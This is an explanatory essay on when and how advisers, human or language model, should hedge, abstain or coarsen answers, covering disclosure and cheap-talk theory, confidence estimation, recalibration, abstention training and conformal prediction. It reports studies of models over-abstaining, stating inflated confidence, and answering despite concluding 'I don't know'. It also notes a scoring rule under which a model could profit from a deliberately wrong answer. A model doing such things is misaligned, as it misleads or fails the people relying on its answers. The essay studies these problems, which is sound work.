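Grossman and Milgrom worked out an extreme case. In Grossman's example, a seller has boxes of apples. The buyer knows that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may label a box vaguely or not at all, but may not lie. If there is no label, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so discloses the number.

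Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. Because the salesman can always reveal everything, any other report the salesman chooses must leave the buyer thinking at least as well of the product as the full facts would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either. Every report, however vague, therefore reveals all that matters to the purchase. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman hides is bad news, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

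There are good reasons to think that advice doesn't usually work like this. If it did, an adviser could never hide low confidence by keeping quiet, because listeners would assume the worst. A buyer can count apples, but nobody can check whether the friend's "70%" was an honest report, and it takes a long record to show whether the friend is calibrated. Sellers want the highest price they can get, while a friend who wants the guest to get home safely has no motive to hide a low figure. The buyer also knows that the seller has counted the apples, whereas the friend may be silent because they have never seen a timetable. Milgrom points out that the proof depends on the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggests a model without that assumption but does not work it out.

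Real listeners may also fail to infer what silence means, as many did in the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021). The case for informative silence is therefore weaker than the theory suggests. With a hedge, the adviser says outright what a listener would otherwise have to work out. An adviser who prefers to stay silent can still help by announcing a rule such as "I only answer when I'm at least 80% sure." A 2015 version of the study supports this kind of remedy, since receivers judged silence more accurately once they knew how often senders disclosed each level of quality.

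### Answerers with interests of their own

Grossman's seller can keep quiet but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a second line of research that starts from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model of what economists call *cheap talk*, the speaker may say anything, true or false, at no cost. The listener hears the message, then takes an action that affects them both.

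In *Lecture 4*, notes for a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version that we can adapt to a garage. A car needs repairs, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The mechanic knows the right amount but would always like the client to spend £100 more. Each of them loses in proportion to the square of the gap between the amount spent and the amount they want spent.

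Suppose the client believed any figure the mechanic named. The mechanic would then add £100 to it. A client who expected this would subtract £100, and the mechanic would add more to make up for it. No exact figure can survive this, but a vague statement can:

- "It's a small job" means that the right amount is below £300, and the client spends £150.
- "It's a big job" means that it is above £300, and the client spends £650.

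If the right amount is exactly £300, the mechanic would like the client to spend £400. That is £250 away from both the £150 the client would spend after hearing "small" and the £650 after hearing "big", so the mechanic has no reason to prefer either statement. If the right amount is below £300, the mechanic does better by saying "small", and if it is above £300, by saying "big". Both statements are therefore honest, and the client can believe them.

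The number of such ranges depends on how far apart the two people's interests are. If the mechanic wanted only £50 extra, he or she could credibly report three ranges, with boundaries at about £133 and £467. If the mechanic wanted £250 extra or more, no such report would be credible, and the client would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that the speaker in their model always, in effect, reports only the range that contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof of one of the theorems and confirms that the theorem holds.

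This changes how a listener should understand a vaguer answer. When B says "Somewhere in the South of France", A concludes that B doesn't know the town. But the mechanic who says "It's a big job" knows the price to the pound. A client who mistakes that vagueness for ignorance may see no reason to ask whose interests it serves.

Fear of blame can have a similar effect. Suppose people blame the friend for a wrong "90%" but never for "it might be running, but don't count on it". If the friend uses this phrase on both the 90% and the 60% nights, the guest can only conclude that the chance is 75%, and rings on both. The average cost over the three kinds of night rises from £13 to £13.33. If the friend also uses the phrase when certain that there is no bus, it carries no information and the average cost is £15, the same as for permanent silence, so "I don't know" would be just as useful and quicker.

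Cheap-talk models always allow a "babbling equilibrium", the term used in Wolitzky's notes. If the listener ignores everything the speaker says, the speaker gains nothing by being informative, and if the speaker is never informative, the listener is right to ignore the speaker. An adviser known for hedging everything may find this equilibrium hard to escape, because an important warning sounds like all the others.

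An adviser who fears blame can decline to answer as easily as hedge, so silence does not remove the conflict of interest. A mechanic who refuses to estimate also leaves the client with no idea whether to expect £150 or £650. Bringing the adviser's interests closer to the client's helps more, for example by recording stated confidences and judging the adviser on how well they match the outcomes. A second opinion may help less than it seems. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) finds that giving the listener some independent evidence can make the expert's own messages less informative.

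### When a listener would pay not to know

So far the guest has always had a definite probability for the bus, but people often don't have one. Someone asked about the chance of a strike next month may honestly be able to say only that it is between 10% and 60%. Philosophers call such beliefs *imprecise probabilities*, and they can lead even a careful listener to prefer not to hear information that takes no effort to get.

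Suppose the guest knows that the bus runs on exactly half of all nights. There is also a ferry, but the guest knows only that its timetable has nothing to do with the bus's, so its chance of running tonight could be anything from 0 to 100%. The friend knows whether the bus and the ferry are doing the same thing tonight, with either both running or neither running, and offers to tell the guest.

If the friend says "both or neither", the chance of a bus becomes *f*, the chance of a ferry, because "both" has a probability of ½*f* and "neither" ½(1 − *f*), so "both" makes up a share *f* of the total. If the friend says "one or the other", the chance of a bus becomes 1 − *f*. Either way, the guest's probability for a bus widens from exactly 50% to anything between 0 and 100%, which is called *dilation*.

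Suppose the guest is cautious and judges each option by its highest average cost across the range. Before the friend speaks, ringing costs £15 and is the best choice. After either reply, ringing could cost as much as £25 and waiting £60, so the guest takes the £20 taxi. Knowing this in advance, the guest would pay up to £5 for the friend to say nothing.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examined cases of this kind in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern also argue that someone who represents uncertainty as a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, and that ignoring it avoids dilation.

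The ferry is an unusual case, but a very wide range can do the same harm. Suppose the friend says "somewhere between 10 and 95%" and the cautious guest uses that range instead of 50%. Ringing could now cost £23 on average, so the guest again takes the taxi, even though ringing looked £5 cheaper at 50%.

A defender of hedging can fairly blame the guest's decision rule. The guest could resolve to ring whatever the friend says, and keep the £15 plan. Someone who gave the ferry a single probability would also avoid the problem, because Good's theorem would apply. But few people will reason this way at a party, so it is safer for the friend to add a best guess to a wide range. "Anywhere from 10 to 95%, but if I had to pick, 50%" still gives the guest a reason to ring.

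Free information can also do harm when other people respond to it. Suppose the taxi driver overhears the friend say "There's no bus tonight" and raises the fare from £20 to £35. If the friend had said nothing and the guest had rung the night line out of earshot, the guest would have paid £25, £5 for the call and £20 for the taxi. The friend's mistake was to speak in front of the driver. Telling the guest privately would have kept the fare at £20 and saved the £5 call as well.

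### A checklist for the answerer

1. **Could the answer change what the person does?** If nothing you can honestly say would make a difference, "I don't know" is enough.
2. **Is there a better source within easy reach?** Name it first. Add a guess only if the source might fail.
3. **Might the person hear "probably" as "yes"?** Give a number, or say what to do about the doubt.
4. **Is the hedge worth everyone's time?** If only a few readers need the details, show a brief warning and give the rest on request.
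5. **Does the person know what your silence means?** If you answer only above a certain confidence, tell them the threshold.
6. **Would you say the same if nobody could blame you?** If not, say what you would have said then.
7. **Is the range very wide?** Add a best guess.

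## Estimating the confidence behind a hedge

The friend at the party has always had a percentage ready, but a real adviser has to estimate one, and its usefulness depends on more than calibration. Suppose the two calibrated advisers, who were each right 60 times in 100, advise the guest with the £20 taxi about a bus that comes on 60% of nights. A third adviser is overconfident, and can tell good nights from bad as well as the one who says "90%" and "30%", but overstates both figures.

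| What the guest hears | What the guest does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| "60%" every night | Takes the taxi | £20 |
| "90%" on half the nights, "30%" on the rest | Waits after "90%", takes the taxi after "30%" | £13 |
| "99%" on half the nights, "95%" on the rest | Waits every night | £24 |

The constant "60%" is true, but it never leads the guest to get out of the taxi, so it is worth no more than silence. The overconfident adviser does £4 worse than silence, but is easier to correct. Anyone who keeps a record of the forecasts will find that "99%" means 90% and "95%" means 30%, and can adjust for this, whereas a record can't make the constant "60%" more informative.

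Discrimination matters less to a guest with a good alternative. With the £5 night line available, the guest would ring it after hearing either "60%" or "30%", and the average costs with the two calibrated advisers would be £13 and £12.50.

Researchers usually score calibration and discrimination separately. *Expected calibration error* groups answers with similar confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. It is 0 for the two calibrated advisers and 0.37 for the overconfident one. The usual score for discrimination is *AUROC*, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The constant adviser scores 0.5, the same as random ranking, and the other two score 0.81.

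Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published AUROC figures for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75% of answers right and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. It becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above, which no method they reviewed reaches on factual questions.

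Yona and colleagues conclude that models should hedge their doubtful answers instead of withholding them. In their simulation, abstaining discards 390 correct answers per thousand questions, and hedging would keep them. But the asker could not separate the correct hedged answers from the wrong ones any better than the abstention threshold does.

### Getting a figure from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The confidence estimate that takes the least computation is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. This method requires access to those probabilities, which some services do not provide. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could use it on the open model Llama 3 8B but not on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

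Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, which is not quite the same as how likely the claim is to be true. For example, "ten past eleven" and "11.10 pm" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing. The problem is worse for a model that reasons before it answers, because it usually settles on an answer during the reasoning. The tokens of the final answer are then close to certain whether the answer is right or wrong. One way around this is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". Researchers call this score P(True).

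Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten replies give 11:10, the confidence is 80%. This multiplies the computation required and needs some way to recognise answers that mean the same thing. The estimate is also coarse, because with four samples the share can only be 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the model has learned the wrong timetable, it will consistently give the same wrong time, and the method will assign that answer high confidence.

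That last weakness also limits a proposal by Yona and colleagues, who want a model's hedges to match its own uncertainty, so that "I'm not sure" means it would probably answer differently if asked again. This is achievable because it depends only on the model. But the guest needs to know how often the bus comes, and a model that made the same mistake every time would still give them the wrong answer confidently.

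The most direct method is to ask the model for a percentage. This works with any chatbot, and the percentage is itself a hedge, but it is often far too high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 0.84.

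Stated confidence also tends to be a weaker guide to correctness than the alternatives. Across five models, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that token probabilities and agreement in meaning both separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence expressed in the wording. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests this is because the stated figure predicts whether the model will later commit to its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. A low figure also doesn't show why the model is unsure. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, found that 18 models struggled to tell a flawed question from a gap in their own ability.

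Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the network as it answers to predict whether the answer is right. Training requires many answers already marked right or wrong, and the probe may learn signs of error that apply only to the questions it was trained on.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, after ordinary training to reason. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from some questions. The model got 63% right. The two right-hand columns show averages over six other question sets, on subjects from trivia to graduate-level science.

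| Source of the confidence | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to judge the answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

On HotpotQA, token probabilities rank answers usefully but overstate the chance that they are correct. The probe is better calibrated but less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence is poor at both calibration and ranking. The order of the methods can change, though. When the researchers trained the model on mathematics instead, token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52, compared with 0.78 for the second model.

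### Correcting the figures

Whatever the source of a score, *recalibration* can translate it into a better probability, much as the guest could learn what "99%" really means. The usual procedure is to collect scores on questions with known answers that played no part in training, and fit a curve from score to frequency of being right. Terven and colleagues did this for Qwen3-14B with 500 trivia questions. They took *z*, the difference between the model's raw scores for "True" and "False", and computed

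confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*αz* + *β*)),

choosing *α* and *β* to fit the 500 results. The average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) fell from 0.314 to 0.189. AUROC stayed at 0.779, because a curve that always rises leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Raising it took a new source of information: a separately trained judge of answers reached 0.852. Conformal prediction also uses questions with known answers, but to build ranges and shortlists.

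How well recalibration works depends on the number of marked questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the open model OLMo 3 7B under a rule that deducted three points for a wrong answer and gave one point for a right one. Showing an answer only when its raw P(True) score passed 75% lost 0.89 points per question. Recalibrating the scores on 100 marked questions cut the loss to 0.04. With 200 marked questions there was a gain of 0.02, and with 2,540 the gain was still only 0.04.

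A correction fitted to one kind of question can fail on another. Moon tested twelve open models, fitting the correction on TriviaQA and applying it to PopQA, which includes many facts about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the models did worse than if they had never answered. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious, which did less harm.

Even within one test, a system can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on one category of request. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one system's calibration error in Portuguese was 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Small groups inflate this measure somewhat, but someone asking when the last bus leaves would still have reason to distrust the overall figure.

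### Whether models act on their own confidence

Once the confidence figure is recalibrated, a line of ordinary code can apply Chow's rule. Recent tests suggest that models are bad at deciding for themselves whether to answer when told how serious a mistake would be, though letting them do so would be more convenient.

Wang and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt offered one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. As the penalty increases over that range, the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 9% to 99%. The models answered almost every question regardless of the penalty. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely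 to be true. Telling the models to use that confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then decided whether each model should answer by applying the threshold to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano's score (adjusted for the size of the penalty) rose from −0.69 to almost exactly 0, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. The stated confidence therefore contained information that the models had not used. But no model scored above 0, the score for never answering, because too many wrong answers came with very high confidence.

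Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same rigidity in eleven models. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models ever abstained, even with penalties as high as 100. In its reasoning on a school mathematics problem with a five-point penalty, DeepSeek-V3 noted an ambiguity in the question and concluded that the safest reply was "I don't know". It then gave a figure anyway, which was marked wrong.

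Some evidence points the other way. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicted abstention in all four models tested, and that altering a model's internal confidence signal changed how often it abstained. In tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, GPT-4o's abstention rate on GPQA rose from 5% to 21% as the penalty grew. But a model that adjusts in the right direction can still abstain too often. Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

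Moon's own experiment shows that a high abstention rate can be misleading, because the models responded to the prompt's wording rather than to the stakes. The twelve open models came from four families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) and had 3 to 8 billion parameters each. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised that to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

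An outside threshold on recalibrated P(True) gave more sensible results. At a threshold of 50%, 46% of answers passed, and 71% of those were right. At 75%, 17% passed and 82% of those were right, and at 90%, 4% passed and 89% of those were right. These figures are optimistic because Moon fitted the recalibration on the same questions. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

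### What lies behind "I don't know"

Zong and colleagues had more success with a fuller prompt. They asked the model for a confidence figure, told it the payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"), and added five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Under those payoffs, answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when confidence is above 70%. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions when simply asked, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

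This is a better choice of which questions to answer, but it still isn't the best one under the announced payoffs. The answers GPT-5 mini gave earned 0.29 points each on average, less than the 0.4 for "I don't know", so always abstaining would have scored higher. The model also responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for a wrong answer. In a version of the prompt without the principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left the error rate at about 42%, while raising the reward from 0.4 to 40 cut it to 29%, give or take 11 points.

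The model answered more questions when it was asked for a confidence figure. Without that request, it answered only 25% of them. Having to put a number on its answers apparently kept it from abstaining on questions it could have got right.

After each "I don't know", the researchers asked the model for its best guess. Judging by their figures, about 20% of GPT-5 mini's guesses were right. The model's stated confidence in the wrong ones was mostly between 10% and 40%, with a peak near 30%, which is a little high but low enough to warn the asker that the guess was probably wrong. Whether withholding the guess was over-abstention depends on the asker. If a correct suggestion would save 30 minutes, a guess with a 20% chance of being right breaks even when checking it takes 6 minutes, and saves five minutes on average when checking takes one.

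### Training for hedges and training for silence

Ordinary reasoning training gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so a guess never costs anything. Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the model must also state a confidence, *q*. Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), gives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% earns 0.2 points on average, while stating 60% earns 0.36. In general the best *q* is the true probability *p*, which earns *p*², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

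A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, can reward a model for giving a deliberately wrong answer. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it would average −0.31 at best, but the model could score 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Squaring the gap between stated confidence and correctness removes that incentive.

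On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under ordinary training. On the six other question sets, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 under ordinary training. An error of 0.21 could still mislead someone whose decision depends on the difference between 60% and 70%. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the method by also using the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

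RLCR gives the asker a guess with a stated confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why a reward like RLCR's suits an adviser who doesn't know the stakes. Suppose askers' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each asker acts on the answer only if the stated confidence passes their threshold. Averaging the model's scores over all askers gives a reward much like the squared penalty.

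In *Reinforced Hesitation*, Mohamadi and colleagues reward a model using the same scoring as Chow's rule, in which a wrong answer loses *L* points. They train a separate model for each value of *L*, so each model suits only askers who would set that penalty. On hard competition math problems, raising *L* from 0 to 10 cut Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% of problems to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. The threshold for answering is fixed in advance, and the asker gets either an unhedged answer or none.

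This can be the better method when the stakes are known. In the researchers' comparison on the same problems, it outscored a threshold on RLCR-style stated confidence whenever mistakes carried a penalty. But it adapts poorly to new stakes. A single model trained on several penalties, with the current penalty stated in the prompt, varied its abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separate models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train one model to follow whatever target the prompt gives. Even if this fully succeeds, the model will still either answer or abstain rather than hedge.

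Terven and colleagues show why this kind of training is difficult. Their models learned by comparing eight replies to the same question and favouring those with above-average rewards. If all eight replies are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward equally, so the comparison doesn't change and the model learns nothing about when to abstain. The best of their four training recipes scored 0.009 points per trivia question, while filtering the original model's answers by recalibrated P(True) scored 0.024 and the separately trained judge scored 0.042. The recipes' results varied too much between runs to rank them reliably, but the study gives little reason to prefer them to a filter. A filter also produces a probability for each answer, which a designer could show to the asker instead of using it only to block answers.

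Several models trained to abstain can together provide a rough hedge. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to their most cautious model first, then to a less cautious one each time the reply was "I don't know". Answers from the first model deserve high confidence, since 95.8% of them were right. The least cautious model, which almost never abstains, was right on 88.6% of all the problems. But in this sequence it received only the 4.6% of problems on which all the others had abstained, and the published totals imply that it got about 32% of those right. A hedge on its answers in the sequence should therefore use the 32% figure instead of its overall accuracy.

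## Choosing between a flagged guess, a range, a shortlist and a coarser answer

Someone who half remembers a date may be 35% sure of the year, 80% sure of the decade and 99% sure of the century. All three figures can be well calibrated, so calibration doesn't settle which answer to give. A vaguer answer is more likely to be true, but less useful if it is. Yaniv and Foster (1995) studied this trade-off in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* by asking people to rank estimates by preference.

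Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, recount a study in which people saw two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". After learning that the true number was 159, they said which estimate was better. Although only the wide range contains 159, 90% preferred the narrow one.

That preference is easy to defend when someone needs a single number. The middle of the narrow range, 145, is 14 away from the truth, slightly closer than the middle of the wide one, 175, which is 16 away. The wide range may be better for someone who needs a safe upper limit. An organiser who needs one chair per country will be nine short with 150 chairs and have 141 spare with 300.

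In Yaniv and Foster's model, an estimate is worse the wider it is and the larger its error is relative to its width. The relative error is |*t* − *m*|/*g*, where *t* is the truth, *m* is the middle of the range and *g* is its width. It is 1.4 for "140–150" and 0.06 for "50–300". For "130–132" it would be 14, because the range is much more precise than the adviser's knowledge allows. Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, give an everyday example in which John promises to be at a meeting at "5:00 pm" and Bill promises "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15, but John seems later.

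But the people in these studies knew the true answer when they judged the estimates, and they had nothing at stake. Someone who hears only "140–150" may take 150 as the maximum. The studies therefore show which estimates earn an adviser credit, and those are not quite the same as the estimates that help.

### What people mean by a range

Advisers seem to give the narrow ranges that listeners like. In the 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster put 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, to three groups of 43 or 44 people. One group chose intervals from ready-made scales, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Another gave ranges they were 95% sure of, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. The ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. Asking for 95% certainty did not produce significantly wider ranges than the other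 methods. To capture the truth 95% of the time, a typical member of the group asked for that certainty would have had to make every range 17 times as wide.

The ranges were still informative, because wider ranges went with larger errors. In the casual-conversation group, the truth was within one and a half widths of the middle of the range about 80% of the time. So when a friend says "the 1920s", it is safer to interpret that as "about 1925, give or take fifteen years" than as "certainly between 1920 and 1930".

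Psychologists usually attribute such narrow ranges to overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster suspect that people are also trying to be useful, since a listener can tell immediately when a range is too wide to help but may not learn for months that a range was wrong. Mandelkern and a co-author likewise argue that people trade accuracy for informativeness when they guess.

### How people choose the grain of an answer

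Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, let people choose between two levels of precision, or *grain*. Forty students at the University of Haifa answered 40 questions at both levels, for instance by giving a 2-year and a 10-year interval for the fall of the Berlin Wall. They then imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee and picked one of their two answers to each question.

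They picked the fine answer 41% of the time, and 59% of their answers were right overall. If they had always picked the fine answer, 32% would have been right, compared with 75% if they had always picked the coarse one. They also chose sensibly, since the fine answer was right half the time when they picked it, but would have been right only 21% of the time when they picked the coarse one.

In a second experiment, 32 students also stated their confidence in each answer. Their confidence averaged 45% for fine answers, but only 28% of those were right. For coarse answers it averaged 71%, and 65% were right. The students overestimated their accuracy more on fine answers than on coarse ones, so they probably gave too many fine answers.

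The researchers tested whether people weigh the value of each answer against its chance of being right, or give the most precise answer that meets a fixed level of confidence. The confidence rule fitted about 90% of choices and the weighing rule 76%, according to a summary in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008). When the experimenters paid more for precision, people required less confidence.

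The simple rule is easy to follow but can discard useful detail. Suppose an adviser requires 75% confidence, and is 70% sure of a year and 76% sure of its decade. Under the rule, the adviser would give only the decade, losing the exact year to gain six percentage points of confidence. For most purposes, "1874, I think" would be more useful.

Ackerman and Goldsmith asked what people do when no answer is both likely enough and precise enough. Someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out might have to say "between 1880 and 1970" to be 80% sure of being right, and few people would say that. In their first experiment, 24 students answered 40 questions, half of them very hard, with ranges as wide as they liked, trying to be as helpful as possible to a friend. If the students had widened every range to reach the same level of confidence, they would have been equally sure of both halves.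 Instead, their confidence averaged 60% on the very hard questions, where 37% of the answers were right, and 71% on the others, where 63% were right. The ranges seem to have been too narrow partly because the students preferred a doubtful answer to a ridiculous one, and partly because they were overconfident.

Another 24 students could also reply "don't know". They did so on 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the others, or more than a third overall. When they did answer, they were right on 39% of the very hard questions and 65% of the others, hardly better than the group that had to answer everything, though their answers may have been narrower.

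On this account, "don't know" often means that the speaker knows nothing precise enough to be worth saying, and speakers judge that by what they think the listener expects. Israeli students who helped to prepare the questions accepted "1920–1950" as a reasonable answer for Franklin Roosevelt's first election as president, but rejected an equally wide range for the year David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, immigrated. But a listener may need less precision than the speaker supposes. Dating *Snow White* to "between 1880 and 1970" would settle a bet about whether it is older than *Star Wars*, yet a friend who hasn't heard about the bet will be too embarrassed to give such a wide range. The friend could avoid this by asking, "How exact do you need it?"

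### Working out the best grain

Return to the date, known to the year with probability 0.35, to the decade with 0.80 and to the century with 0.99. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 if it names the year, 0.6 if it names the decade and 0.1 if it names the century, and any wrong answer costs 0.5. With *p* again the probability of being right, and *v* the worth of a right answer, the expected value is

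*pv* − 0.5(1 − *p*).

The year comes to 0.025, the decade to 0.38 and the century to 0.094, so the decade is best. The year is barely better than silence. Other people asking the same question would want a different answer:

| Who is asking | Worth of a right year, decade, century | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of saying the year | Decade | Century | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A curious reader | 1, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.38 | 0.094 | Decade |
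| A writer about to print it | 1, 0.6, 0.1 | 5 | −2.90 | −0.52 | 0.049 | Century |
| A witness under oath | 1, 0.6, 0.1 | 20 | −12.65 | −3.52 | −0.101 | Silence |
| A quiz contestant | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | Year |
| A librarian shelving by century | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.70 | 0.985 | Century |

For the first three people, who differ only in the penalty for a mistake, naming the decade is best up to a penalty of about 2. Naming the century is best from there up to 9.9, and giving no answer is best beyond that. An adviser who could only name the year or abstain would start abstaining at a penalty of 0.54, even though a coarser answer would be better than none up to 9.9. Much unnecessary abstention may come from considering only one level of precision.

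The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. Someone who is told "1874" when the truth is 1876 is misled much less than someone who is told the wrong century. Where near misses are still useful, the case for the finer answer is stronger than it appears from the table.

An adviser can also give both a coarse and a precise answer, such as "the 1870s, most likely 1874". Because this contains both the decade and the year, Blackwell's theorem implies that a listener who understands it can do at least as well as with either part alone. The drawbacks are that the answer is a few words longer and the listener may remember only "1874". A contestant who can give only one answer, or someone filling in a database field that accepts only one entry, still has to choose.

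### Backing off to a broader answer

Software can apply the fixed-confidence rule to anything that belongs to nested categories. Suppose an image classifier gives a photo a 45% chance of showing a spaniel, 40% a terrier, 10% a wolf and 5% a cat. It finds the chance of a broader category by adding up the chances of its members, so "dog" gets 85% and "member of the dog family" 95%. If the designer requires 80%, the classifier moves up from "spaniel" to "dog". Deng and co-authors developed a method of this kind for image recognition in their 2012 paper *Hedging Your Bets*.

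Tests of factual knowledge usually accept one answer at one level of detail, so a model that correctly names the decade may score nothing when the accepted answer is a year. *GRANOLA QA*, which Yona and co-authors published in 2024, grades answers at several levels of detail. This rewards a model for giving a coarser answer where it would otherwise guess or decline.

Adding up the chances works only if they are roughly calibrated. If they aren't, the designer needs a way to guarantee the error rate without relying on them.

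### Conformal prediction, from scores to a shortlist

*Conformal prediction* provides such a guarantee by turning almost any measure of confidence into a shortlist or range that contains the truth at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version. Suppose a chatbot gives a probability to each possible time of the last bus, and a designer wants shortlists that contain the right time in 90% of cases.

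1. Collect 99 similar questions with known answers.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the chatbot gave to the right answer from 1. This is the question's score. A high score means that the chatbot thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with *n* questions and an acceptable error rate *α*, take the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
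4. For a new question, score every candidate answer in the same way, and list those that score no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the shortlist contains every time with a probability of at least 15%. On a night when the chatbot gives 60% to 11:10, 25% to 11:25 and 10% to 11:40, the list is "11:10 or 11:25". If it gives 96% to 11:10, the list has one entry. If it spreads its probability evenly over five times, the list contains all five, so the length of the list shows how unsure the chatbot is.

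The guarantee holds because the new question is just like the other 99, so its score is equally likely to fall at any place when all 100 scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right answer's score is no higher than the cut-off and the answer is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the chatbot's probabilities are inaccurate, though poor probabilities make the lists longer.

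The same steps produce ranges. If the score is the size of the chatbot's error and the 90th smallest error is 12 minutes, the chatbot answers every new question with its best guess plus or minus 12 minutes. Yaniv and Foster's widening factor does much the same for human ranges, with the error measured in range widths as the score. A guarantee can require a range so wide that it would help almost nobody. For example, widening "1920 to 1930" by the typical factor of 17 gives "1840 to 2010".

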